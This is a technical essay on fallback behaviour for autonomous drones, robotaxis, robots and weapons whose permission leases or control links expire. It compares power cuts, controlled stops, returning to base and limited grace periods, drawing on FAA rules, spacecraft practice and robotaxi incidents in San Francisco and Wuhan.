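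The board advises pilots to measure the height of nearby power lines above the take-off point before a mapping flight. That would not be enough for a drone operating on a lease, because the lease can expire anywhere on the route, and there may be a cable or branch overhead. The operator would have to check that the air above the entire route is clear up to the return height. Flying the whole mission at the return height would be simpler, because the drone would not have to climb to return. A drone that has to descend to deliver a parcel could climb back to its cruising height through the same air it came down through.

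The most basic failure is that the vehicle does not start its return. Afman and colleagues mention a US Navy unmanned helicopter, weighing about 3,000 pounds, that flew by itself for 30 minutes in 2010 after a software fault cut its link to its pilots.

### Permission for the flight home

The main objection to returning to base is that it requires moving without current permission. An issuer that refuses renewal may want the drone out of the air, but returning keeps it flying for another five minutes, possibly over more people.

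But the issuer can approve the return before departure, as Chepuri and Srivastava propose for emergency actions. Aviation already plans for lost control links in a similar way. CANSO expects operators to give air traffic organisations detailed plans, with aeronautical charts showing lost-link routes, diversion sites and any places for ending a flight. For a drone with a lease, the issuer could sign a second credential before take-off that becomes usable only when the lease expires. It would specify the route home, height, landing site and time limit. A return that should take 300 seconds might have a limit of 450, to allow for the climb and some extra wind, after which the drone would have to land wherever it was.

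This answers the objection about authority, but the approval may be out of date by the time the drone uses it. The police may have closed the airspace on the route home, or a crane may have gone up beside it. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive a warning about either. A short flight reduces this problem, because less can change between take-off and return.

Prior approval also does not protect a drone with a dangerous defect. Suppose a defect would cause a crash once an hour on average, and descending takes 50 seconds wherever the drone lands. If the drone lands at once, its chance of crashing first is 1.4 per cent. If it flies home for 300 seconds and then lands, the chance is 9.3 per cent. If one expiry in a hundred comes from such a defect, returning adds about one crash for every 1,300 expiries. Returning is still better if landing at once on unprepared ground causes equally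 serious accidents more often than that, which it might over a town but probably would not over empty fields. A defect that caused a crash every ten minutes would make the case for landing at once much stronger.

The FAA's pending rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, Part 108, also relies on advance approval. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need the agency's approval for the area where they intend to fly, and would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for lost communications. *Iridium Satellite Connectivity for BVLOS Drone Operations*, an Unmanned Systems Technology feature promoting a satellite network, places these duties in proposed section 108.165 and says that operators would have to meet them before departure. The fact sheet does not say that aircraft must return to base, so an operator could presumably propose landing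 on the spot instead. It covers lost communications but does not mention expiring permission.

The final text may differ from the proposal, which the FAA published on 7 August 2025. By law, the agency has 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. It sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its substance was not yet public. Two reports give reason to expect few changes on lost links. Ryan reported that when the agency reopened the proposal for comment in January, it asked about right of way and about how aircraft make themselves visible to each other electronically. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Transportation Department, told an industry event that the published rule would be very close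 to what was already public.

The FAA has proposed requiring operators to report lost communications and unplanned landings. If this requirement is adopted, reports that include how long each outage lasted and where it happened would give designers evidence they now lack about how often a drone with a given lease would have returned to base unnecessarily.

The phrase "adequate communications coverage" is a weak point. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, a commentary on the proposal's wording, criticises it for setting no technical threshold and suggests, as an example, requiring the control link to be available more than 99 per cent of the time. A percentage would not be enough for a drone on a lease. The illustrative radio link used earlier would pass, at 99.3 per cent, yet a drone with a ten-second lease on it would still turn back needlessly about once every two hours.

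## The case for carrying on for a limited time, then stepping down

Cutting power, stopping nearby and flying home all interrupt the machine's task, and the interruption can be the most dangerous part of an expiry. Suppose a five-metre car travelling at 10 metres a second loses its lease 10 metres before a level crossing that is ten metres wide. If it brakes immediately at 4 metres per second squared, it stops after 12.5 metres, with its front end on the crossing. If it drives on for two seconds and then brakes at the same rate, it stops with its rear end 7.5 metres past the crossing. A drone with a parcel halfway down its tether, or a forklift with a pallet raised overhead, is also easier to stop safely a little later.

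A grace period is a limited time in which a machine may keep working after its permission expires, on terms the issuer approved in advance. The machine then steps down, losing permissions in stages and ending with a power cut, a controlled stop or a return to base.

The case for a grace period depends on silence usually being a fault and seldom a refusal. Let p be the probability that the issuer has refused permission, h the harm done by each second of movement after a refusal, and c the harm done by interrupting the task. A task that needs t more seconds is then worth finishing if

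p × h × t < c

If one expiry in a hundred is a refusal to renew permission, and an interruption does as much harm as one second of movement after a refusal, the machine should finish any task that takes less than 100 seconds.

However, the probability of a refusal, p, rises as the silence continues, because radio faults tend to clear and refusals do not. With the first illustrative radio link, where outage lengths are exponentially distributed, p rises from 1 per cent at expiry to 11 per cent after ten seconds and 60 per cent after twenty. By then, only a task with less than two seconds left is worth finishing. With the second link, where outages cluster behind hills and buildings, p is still only about 2 per cent after twenty seconds, and the machine could reasonably continue for another 50. Greater harm shortens the limit just as a higher probability does. If the refusal concerned a defect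 that made each second a hundred times as harmful, the original limit of 100 seconds would fall to one.

A ten-second lease followed by twenty seconds of unrestricted flight is equivalent to a thirty-second lease. A grace period differs from a longer lease only if the machine does less during it, which is a reason to withdraw permissions gradually.

Carrying on for a limited time is especially useful when the issuer fails. In the earlier example, a forty-second server failure made a thousand drones with thirty-second leases start their fallbacks at almost the same time. If they had first flown on more slowly for another thirty seconds, all of them would still have been in the air when the server came back, so none would have landed in someone's garden.

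### Spacecraft that can wait for days

Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft changes its configuration to try to restore contact. A lack of commands, rather than an expired lease, triggers this change.

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* lists many ordinary causes of such a silence, including a failed ground antenna, a spacecraft pointing the wrong way, and a controller accidentally switching off the spacecraft's radio. The command-loss response repeats until a command gets through, while the other automatic responses disable themselves after their last step so that a false alarm cannot keep them running.

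Voyager 2 needed this response less than a year after launch. In April 1978, its controllers let a week pass without sending it a command, so a seven-day timer ran out and the spacecraft switched from its main radio receiver to its backup. Controllers could not get through because a fault limited the backup to a very narrow band of frequencies. After about twelve hours, the spacecraft switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. The controllers had to wait another week for the timer to switch the spacecraft to the backup again, and then reached it by calculating the exact frequency it could receive. If the spacecraft had shut down permanently after a week of silence, an oversight on Earth would have ended its mission.

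The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the wider practice at the NASA centre that ran Voyager. After a fault, a spacecraft normally stops its non-critical activities, turns off equipment it does not need, and enters a safe state in which it can still receive commands. It holds this state for at least two weeks. Where possible, it tries mild responses before severe ones.

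During a critical event, the priorities change. A spacecraft arriving at a planet may have only one chance to fire its engine and enter orbit. If a fault occurs then, the automatic system has to complete the manoeuvre, even at some risk to the spacecraft. Stopping the engine halfway could leave the spacecraft undamaged but on a path away from the planet.

The laboratory also requires that a fault response triggered by mistake not endanger the spacecraft or the mission, although this is only a goal during critical events. Designers of leases could adopt the same requirement, since leases may expire by mistake far more often than anyone refuses to renew them.

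But a spacecraft between planets has nobody beneath it, so carrying on uses some fuel and electricity, whereas a drone that carries on puts people at risk. The laboratory also does not require automatic protection against sabotage or operator errors, so its designers can treat silence as a fault to repair, while the designer of a lease has to allow for an issuer that is silent on purpose. A response that repeats until someone answers can also go on indefinitely, so a drone or a car would need a final deadline.

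Spacecraft with people aboard have a stricter requirement. NASA's *HR-39* requires a crewed system to be able to run any function whose loss would be catastrophic by itself, without contact with Earth. The accompanying guidance extends this to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated. The same rule could apply on a smaller scale to a robotaxi whose lease has expired. It would lose permission to drive, but would still unlock its doors, light the cabin and connect its passengers to someone who could help.

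### Refusing the next start

Some US car lenders use a device that disables a car only once its engine is off. The device, called a starter interrupt, is a relay in the circuit that powers the starter motor. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender opens the relay remotely, and the car will not start the next time. An engine needs its starter for only a second or two, so a correctly wired device does not affect a car that is already running.

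Some older models worked almost like a real lease. After each payment, the lender gave the borrower a code to type into a keypad in the car. Without a new code, the car would not start once the next payment was overdue.

Borrowers have still reported failures. One told Nevada legislators that her lender had shut off her car while she was driving on a Las Vegas freeway. Manufacturers say their devices cannot stop a moving car, but an installer could make that possible by wiring the relay into the ignition or fuel circuit, which an engine needs to keep running.

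Even a device that works as designed can do harm, because someone may need the parked car. Another borrower in Las Vegas could not start hers to take a feverish child to hospital. Many devices therefore have an emergency override, typically for 24 hours. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a loan company, USASF Servicing, in August 2023, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times, including when the borrowers were not in default.

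Waiting for the next start avoids a dangerous interruption but sets no limit on how long the car can keep going. With a full tank, it might travel 600 kilometres before the driver has to turn off the engine. That delay is acceptable to a lender owed a late payment, but not to an issuer that has found a fault in the brakes. A robotaxi operator could let a car finish its current trip but not accept another, with a limit of perhaps ten minutes in case the trip is long.

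### Losing some permissions and keeping others

When a lease expires, some permissions can last longer than others. A weapon could lose permission to attack but keep permission to fly, since letting it fly home is much less dangerous than letting it choose a target.

A clause in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, fits this approach. As Burak Oktenli explains in another article for the Modern War Institute, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the relevant limits of time, area and operating conditions should end it or get further input from its operator before continuing. An expired lease could trigger the clause only if a valid lease were one of those limits. The clause does not specify what happens after the attack ends, so the weapon could circle, fly back or come down somewhere harmless.

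The original 2012 directive also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen.

Oktenli considers a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives onto it. In his example, the weapon's data link drops and its satellite navigation becomes unreliable. He proposes that designers list in advance the evidence each type of action needs, such as a confirmed target identity for an attack or a sound position estimate for navigation. The weapon would then immediately lose only the permissions whose evidence had failed, and would regain them slowly. It might lose permission to attack but could still follow a target, relay data, move elsewhere or return to a set area.

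His earlier Modern War Institute article, which recommended aborting a high-stakes action when no authorization arrives, bases the need for approval on each action's consequences. A machine might reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but it would need a person's explicit approval for a strike near civilian infrastructure.

The same article contains a good argument against relying on such lists. Oktenli warns that steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm, which a check on individual actions can miss. For example, a drone that has lost permission to attack but may still track a target and relay its position could guide another weapon to it. To withdraw the ability to attack, a designer would have to consider what the remaining permissions allow together, including when the drone works with other machines.

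The division is easier for a delivery drone. After expiry, it could keep permission to cruise and land but lose permission to descend over a customer's garden. If its tether was already down, it could have twenty seconds to finish lowering the parcel or release it, because flying off with a trailing line would be worse.

### Sizing the steps of a timed sequence

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets the legged robot Spot carry out several responses in turn. A program on the network gives the robot a policy, which is a list of actions with a time for each, and must then check in regularly. Each check-in resets the policy's timer to zero. If the check-ins stop, each action occurs automatically when the timer reaches its set time. As with Spot's stop endpoints, a missed check-in, rather than an expired lease, triggers the response.

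The company's example has four steps:

| Time since last check-in | Action |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Record an event |
| 15 seconds | Begin retracing the path to regain contact |
| 25 seconds | Shut off motor power |
| 60 seconds | Turn off the robot |

The order is sensible, but the times would not suit most returns. The robot has only ten seconds to retrace its path before its motors stop, which is enough for ten metres at one metre a second. If it was following a stored route and kept walking away for the first fifteen seconds, it would turn round fifteen metres past the point of its last check-in and stop five metres short of that point, possibly still out of contact.

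If the robot returns at the same speed it travelled out, the return takes at least as long as the delay before it. With a fifteen-second delay, the motors should stay on until at least 30 seconds after the last check-in, plus a few seconds to turn round and reconnect. To walk back the full 83 metres in the earlier warehouse example, the robot would need motor power until about 98 seconds. The last step, turning off the robot, would also have to happen later than 60 seconds, because by then the robot would have walked back only 45 metres.

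The robot could also start its return sooner, to leave enough time to complete it. If it turned round after five seconds, it could be back at the point of its last check-in by ten, well before its motors stopped at 25. But it would then turn back for many brief interruptions that would have cleared by themselves.

The gap between the last two steps matters if the first of them fails. The service offers one action that brings the robot to a controlled stop before turning off its motors, and another that immediately cuts power to the motors and computers. If the controlled stop in the example is set for 25 seconds and fails, the robot could walk for another 35 seconds, or 35 metres, before the final cut. Moving that cut to 30 seconds would reduce the distance to five metres. It would also turn off the computers sooner, so an operator who regained contact would have less time to use the cameras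 to see where the robot was. In a place that people cannot enter, a designer might leave the computers on until the battery ran low.

Timers can also conflict. Registering a stop endpoint automatically adds a policy with the same timeout, so an endpoint with a short timeout can end a return early here too. Boston Dynamics lets users delete the automatic policy, but that would remove the protection along with the conflict.

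The service enforces nothing by default, and Spot can operate without a policy. Programs can add or remove policies at any time. A policy tied to one program's claim to control the robot disappears when another program takes control. An operator who relied on the sequence as a fallback would have to check before each mission that it was still in place.

### Slowing down in stages

Stages can also reduce a machine's speed. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the US military research agency DARPA, describes four levels of authority for a small wheeled rover.

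| Level | What the rover may do |
|---|---|
| A3 | Operate with full autonomy at full speed |
| A2 | Operate with restrictions at half speed |
| A1 | Return home at a quarter of full speed |
| A0 | Nothing, because its motors are disabled |

The trigger is falling trust in the rover's sensors. Software compares the sensors with one another and produces a trust score, τ, between zero and one. It then multiplies a base level of authority by τ and by two further terms, a gate and a damping factor:

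A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

Because the terms are multiplied together, authority falls to zero if any of them does. Under a lease, time since expiry could replace sensor trust as one of the terms. After its lease expires, a drone that normally flies at 15 metres a second might spend ten seconds at full speed, twenty at half speed and thirty at a quarter. It would cover about 410 metres in that minute, compared with 900 at full speed.

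The levels would need changes for an aircraft because, unlike a rover on the ground, a slow aircraft can be blown backwards. A drone slowed from 15 metres a second to a quarter of that would have an airspeed of 3.75 metres a second, so it would move backwards if it tried to return home into a wind of 5 metres a second.

Stepping through the levels can also take too long. Oktenli's project page, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, describes a guard that allows at most two changes of level in any ten seconds, to stop the rover from switching back and forth. Going from A3 to A0 one level at a time takes three changes. If the guard also applied to reductions, and the rover could not skip a level, its motors could stay on for several seconds after it should have disabled them. The guard should therefore limit only increases in authority.

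Oktenli reports that in 350 simulated runs, 3.4 per cent of actions were unsafe with his system of levels, compared with 42.3 per cent with a simple threshold and 18.7 per cent with Simplex. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance that switches from a complex controller to a simpler one.

These figures are self-reported, and no independent reviewer has checked them. Oktenli's deposit of the project's files, also called *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), confirms that the 350 runs covered seven fault scenarios and that the system had been validated only in simulation as of March. The design has also changed since his report from earlier that month, *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), which has five levels instead of four.

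The definition of "unsafe" is a bigger problem. For the physical tests he proposes, Oktenli counts an action as unsafe if a motor command exceeds the speed or turning limit for the current authority level. If the simulation used the same definition, it measured how well each controller obeyed the limits of Oktenli's own scheme. Under this definition, a rover would count as unsafe for crossing an empty yard at full speed when the scheme called for half speed, but not for hitting someone at a permitted speed. A controller with only two settings, full speed and stop, would do badly on this measure even if it never hit anything. Counting collisions or measuring how close the rover came to people would give a fairer comparison.

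Graded authority has also failed in another simulation. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy that restricts an AI agent when trust in it falls. The policy restricted the agent quickly when trust dropped suddenly. When the same decline happened gradually, the rule for rapid restriction never took effect, and the policy allowed too much authority for most of the decline, longer than a simpler rule that lowered and raised authority in the same way. The simulation used synthetic data and no actual agent, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. A timer avoids the problem because each stage begins on schedule, however slowly the machine's condition worsens.

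### Limiting what a machine can do with the extra time

The main objection to a grace period is that it also gives extra time to a machine that should have stopped. On a ten-second lease, the drone in the earlier illustration could travel up to 157.5 metres after its last renewal. A sixty-second grace period raises that to almost 1,060 metres. If the issuer refused renewal because of a dangerous defect, all of the extra distance adds risk.

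Designers can reduce this risk by limiting how long the machine carries on, where it can go and what it can do. A drone free to fly in any direction for sixty seconds at 15 metres a second could reach any point within 900 metres, an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. If it had to slow to half speed and stay within 50 metres of its planned route, it could cover only about 0.045 square kilometres. Allowing it to descend only at marked sites would keep it from coming down in people's gardens.

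Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A separate timer that cuts the power can enforce the time limit even if the rest of the software has failed. An area limit also needs a trustworthy position fix, and a limit on functions needs a trusted program between the planner and the motors.

The time limit also has to cover repeated grace periods. If every renewal restored the full 60-second grace period, a drone with a 10-second lease could stay in the air indefinitely on one renewal every 70 seconds, and the lease would barely restrict it. Capping the total grace time per flight prevents this. With a cap of 120 seconds, for example, the drone could use two full grace periods or several shorter ones. Once it had used all 120 seconds, it would have to land or return as soon as another lease expired.

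No cap helps if the drone has a defect in a part it needs to stay in the air, such as a crack in a propeller. At the earlier illustrative rate of one crash an hour, a sixty-second grace period adds a 1.7 per cent chance of crashing. A vibration sensor could end the grace period early and make the drone land at once, but it would detect only the kinds of damage that the designers thought to look for.

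## Whether a stopped vehicle is safe, and who gets it moving again

The arguments for the four responses differ first on whether it is acceptable to leave a vehicle stopped. A power cut and a controlled stop both rely on the assumption that it is. The harm a stopped car does depends on where it is and how long it stays there, and how long it stays depends on who is allowed to move it and how soon they can.

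Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis, and none of the incidents below is a confirmed lease expiry. In San Francisco, cars waited for replies to their confirmation requests, and some later ran out of battery in a traffic jam. In Wuhan, about a hundred cars stopped for reasons that were still not public months later. In an older case, a car moved after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

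### Unanswered requests in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant, who does not drive it, and waits for the answer before going. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant sends advice about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds.

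The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's first account, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and at about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

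Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is about two stops per car and at least 53 hours of standing still in total. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people moved the remaining cars by hand. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 of these retrievals in its summary of a public hearing in March 2026. (It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not of cars.)

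The total exaggerates the effect of the unanswered requests. Waymo's count includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers and ordinary events such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle, and some of the cars that people retrieved had parked out of the way. But a car that blocked a junction for an hour and one that paused for two minutes count equally. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

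According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge that stopped the cars also delayed city staff who were trying to get them moved. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

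Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, questions whether such a car has reached a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he wants the industry's standard definition to include a minimum requirement for any stopped state. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not have paused would not meet it. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could call almost any standstill a minimal risk condition, and a lease that ended in one would appear to have a sound end state.

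Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests. This is like an issuer granting permission in advance to every car in an area. Fewer cars will wait at junctions, but the change also removes some of the human checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The effect on safety depends on how often a human assistant would have told a car not to cross.

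The notice of a blackout also has to reach the cars. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help. They also could not have received the notice unless Waymo had sent it before the network failed. The change also applies only to dark signals, and cars can stall for other reasons. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

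### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at around 8.57 pm. Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, describes videos of cars on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

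*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives the account of Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. A journey that normally takes about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Lu could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times) reports that other passengers were afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. Being able to open the doors helped these passengers much less than it would have if their cars had stopped beside a pavement.

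The stopped cars were also a hazard to the traffic behind them. Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes an SUV driver's encounter with a robotaxi that had stopped suddenly. The authorities ruled that both sides shared liability. If drivers behind bear part of the cost of such crashes, an operator has less reason to choose a better place to stop.

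The cause remained officially unexplained for months. The police's preliminary finding was a system failure, a term broad enough to cover many causes. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. By 5 September, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars had stopped at once that their communication with Baidu's central system had probably broken down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents this as fact without naming an official source, and adds that the lost connection triggered a minimal-risk strategy that stopped the cars where they were. If this account is correct, the Wuhan cars lost their link together and fell back on a controlled stop, which is the closest known parallel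 to a fleet's leases all expiring at once. But a faulty software update could also stop a hundred cars at once, and better handling of lost links would not prevent that.

Chinese regulators are moving towards rules for the first case. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft mandatory standard, completed on 16 June, would require a car's onboard system to choose a reasonable response when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August. Industry analysts cited by FintecDaily say it came back mainly on suburban roads with simpler traffic, where another stop would presumably do less harm.

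### Waiting until the battery is flat

A stopped car still uses energy while its systems are on. On 4 July 2026, nearly 100,000 people came to see fireworks near San Francisco's Golden Gate (Lautier, *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*). Crowds, traffic and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, and some ran out of battery (SlashGear, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, 2026). Waymo's staff and the local authorities needed several hours to reach the cars and clear them (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). These cars were stuck in traffic, not waiting for permission, but a car waiting for a renewal would use up its battery in the same way.

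Suppose a stationary robotaxi uses three kilowatts to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning. With nine kilowatt-hours left in its battery, it can wait for three hours before it loses power, which nobody planned for when it made a controlled stop. Renewing its permission after that won't get it moving, so an operator who could have moved it with one message has to send a tow truck.

The designers could make the car keep enough energy in reserve to reach a parking space, as a drone keeps enough to fly home. If the car uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, one kilowatt-hour takes it five kilometres, which is usually enough. If nobody was inside, the car could also turn off everything except its radio, hazard lights and door locks. It would then draw half a kilowatt, and the other eight kilowatt-hours would last 16 hours instead of two hours and 40 minutes.

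### When moving did the harm

The Wuhan and San Francisco cases favour moving a stopped car out of the way. The best-known case against doing so is the crash that ended the driverless service of Cruise, then owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and braked to a stop. The robotaxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

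Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. It told the US road safety regulator that the car had classified the impact as a side collision and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after side collisions. The new software was meant to keep a car stationary after a crash like this one. A designer might choose the same pull-over manoeuvre for an expired lease, although this case did not involve an expired permission or a failed link. Here the pedestrian would have been better off if the car had stayed in its lane.

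The two kinds of case are compatible, because moving a car has a roughly fixed cost while leaving it in a lane has a cost that grows with time. Let m be the expected harm of moving the car to the shoulder, r the harm it does each minute in the lane, s the harm it does each minute on the shoulder, and T the number of minutes until someone clears it. Moving it does less harm if

m < (r − s) × T

Suppose moving a car from the lane to the shoulder does as much harm as leaving it stopped in the lane for ten minutes, and waiting on the shoulder does almost none. The car should then move if the wait is likely to be longer than ten minutes. A car that usually gets a reply within seconds should stay where it is, but in a blackout the same car there might wait for half an hour, so it should find somewhere to park.

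After a collision, m can be very large because someone may be under the car or trapped against it. A car that has hit something should therefore stay where it is until a person has checked around and beneath it, and this rule should override any fallback that an expired lease would start. A remote operator may be unable to make that check with only the car's cameras.

### What must happen before a car leaves the stopped state

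ISO 23793-1, the standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires a person to interact with the system before a stopped car resumes operation, as Kröger and Brettin explain in their study of how cars leave the stopped state. The European Union's looser rules require confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone, which can come from the car's own checks, a person on board, a remote operator, or a combination of these. The EU leaves the detailed procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

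Under German and Swiss rules, the car proposes one or more manoeuvres for returning to traffic, and the remote operator checks them and accepts one. In Germany, the operator must also suggest an alternative if the stationary car requests one, but the car can carry it out only if the driving system accepts it. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the car away, only a driver who is physically present may do so.

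The German arrangement could leave a car stuck even when the operator is in contact and willing to help. Smith speculated that the cars in San Francisco might have got stuck this way, by rejecting everything their assistants recommended. Waymo attributed the waits to slow replies instead, but a designer should plan for both causes.

A vehicle stopped by an expired lease would easily pass the EU's test, because a new renewal removes the cause of the stop. But a renewal does not show, for example, that the next lane is clear or that the passenger is still inside. A fuller clearance procedure could have these steps.

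1. The issuer sends a new renewal that it signed after the car stopped.
2. The car tests its brakes, steering, sensors and battery.
3. A person looks at live pictures from inside and outside the car and checks why it stopped.
4. The car proposes a manoeuvre, and the person accepts or rejects it.
5. The latch clears and the car pulls away slowly, while the person watches until it has rejoined the traffic.

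Steps 3 to 5 need a working connection, which the car may not have if its permission expired because it lost that connection. In that case, someone has to travel to the car. The Los Angeles Times reported that one passenger in Wuhan was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

Human clearance also means that every false expiry creates work for someone. On the illustrative radio link used earlier, a thousand cars with ten-second leases would keep 25 people busy full time if each clearance took three minutes. With thirty-second leases, one person could clear an hour's false expiries in ten minutes. An operator could let cars restart by themselves after very short interruptions, but would lose some of the protection of latching.

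### The remote operator's choices

According to Kröger and Brettin, an operator can leave a stopped car where it is, return it to normal traffic, or have it "limp" slowly to a better place.

The operator has the strongest reason to act when a car has stopped in a motorway lane, but moving it can make matters worse. The connection may fail partway through the move, leaving the car in a more dangerous position. A faulty car may swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have seen the car standing still may not expect it to move.

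A car stopped on a motorway shoulder is usually safest staying there, because rejoining means merging with fast traffic from a standstill. Kröger and Brettin therefore accept that an operator might leave a car on the shoulder even though it could drive. In towns, other drivers are slower and more used to stopped vehicles. The operator should still try to move a car that has stopped in a lane, but one at the side of the road can usually wait for a mechanic.

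A shoulder that was safe when the car stopped may become dangerous as traffic changes, so Kröger and Brettin recommend ending the stopped state as soon as possible. Flooding can also make a stopping place unsafe. In the November storm, water rose to three feet in some parts of San Francisco, according to Slashdot, and a car stopped at the edge of such a flood could not have stayed there safely. In some cases, the operator will have only two options, both unacceptable, and Kröger and Brettin warn that the choice may have legal consequences.

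The work is demanding. The operator has to understand what is happening inside and outside the car, possibly from incomplete data, and may have to talk to the passengers. The operator then has to make sure the cause of the stop is gone, plan the return to traffic, sometimes take control, and monitor the car afterwards. These tasks can come suddenly after hours with little to do, and may involve several vehicles at once. Kröger and Brettin expect errors to be fairly likely at first and less common with experience.

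Kröger and Brettin base this on expert judgement. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, they worked through five of their nearly 30 reasons for stopping by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. This is a good way to find tasks that regulators have overlooked, but it does not measure how often operators make mistakes. The study also covers only private cars. Kröger and Brettin note that fleets would add difficulties, such as a shoulder too small for several stopped vehicles.

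### Why one shared cause overwhelms the staff

An operator can have fewer remote assistants than cars as long as the cars' problems are independent, because the cars then rarely need help at the same moment. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars, so the following example uses invented figures.

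A company has 800 cars on the road and 20 assistants on duty, and each request takes one minute to answer. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help on average once every two hours, so the company receives about seven requests a minute and could handle 20. If the requests are independent, the chance that more than 20 cars need an assistant at the same moment is below one in 100,000. The company appears to have far more staff than it needs.

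Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs confirmation after every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, that is 40 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can answer. The queue grows, but more and more slowly, because waiting cars don't send new requests. About 310 cars are standing still after half an hour. The number levels off at 400, when the 400 cars still driving send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer. Each car then alternates between 20 minutes of driving and 20 minutes of waiting.

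Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait to less than a minute, but on ordinary evenings more than four-fifths of them would be idle. On-call staff would cost less but would arrive after the queue had formed. Halving the number of requests works almost as well as doubling the staff, so Waymo's blackout notice is a sensible remedy for dark signals.

A mass expiry would be worse than this, because all the cars would stop at nearly the same time. If one server failure stopped all 800 cars and each took three minutes to clear, 20 people would need two hours to clear them all, and the average wait would be about an hour. The wait would be the same whether the shared cause was a power cut, a software fault or a deliberate attack.

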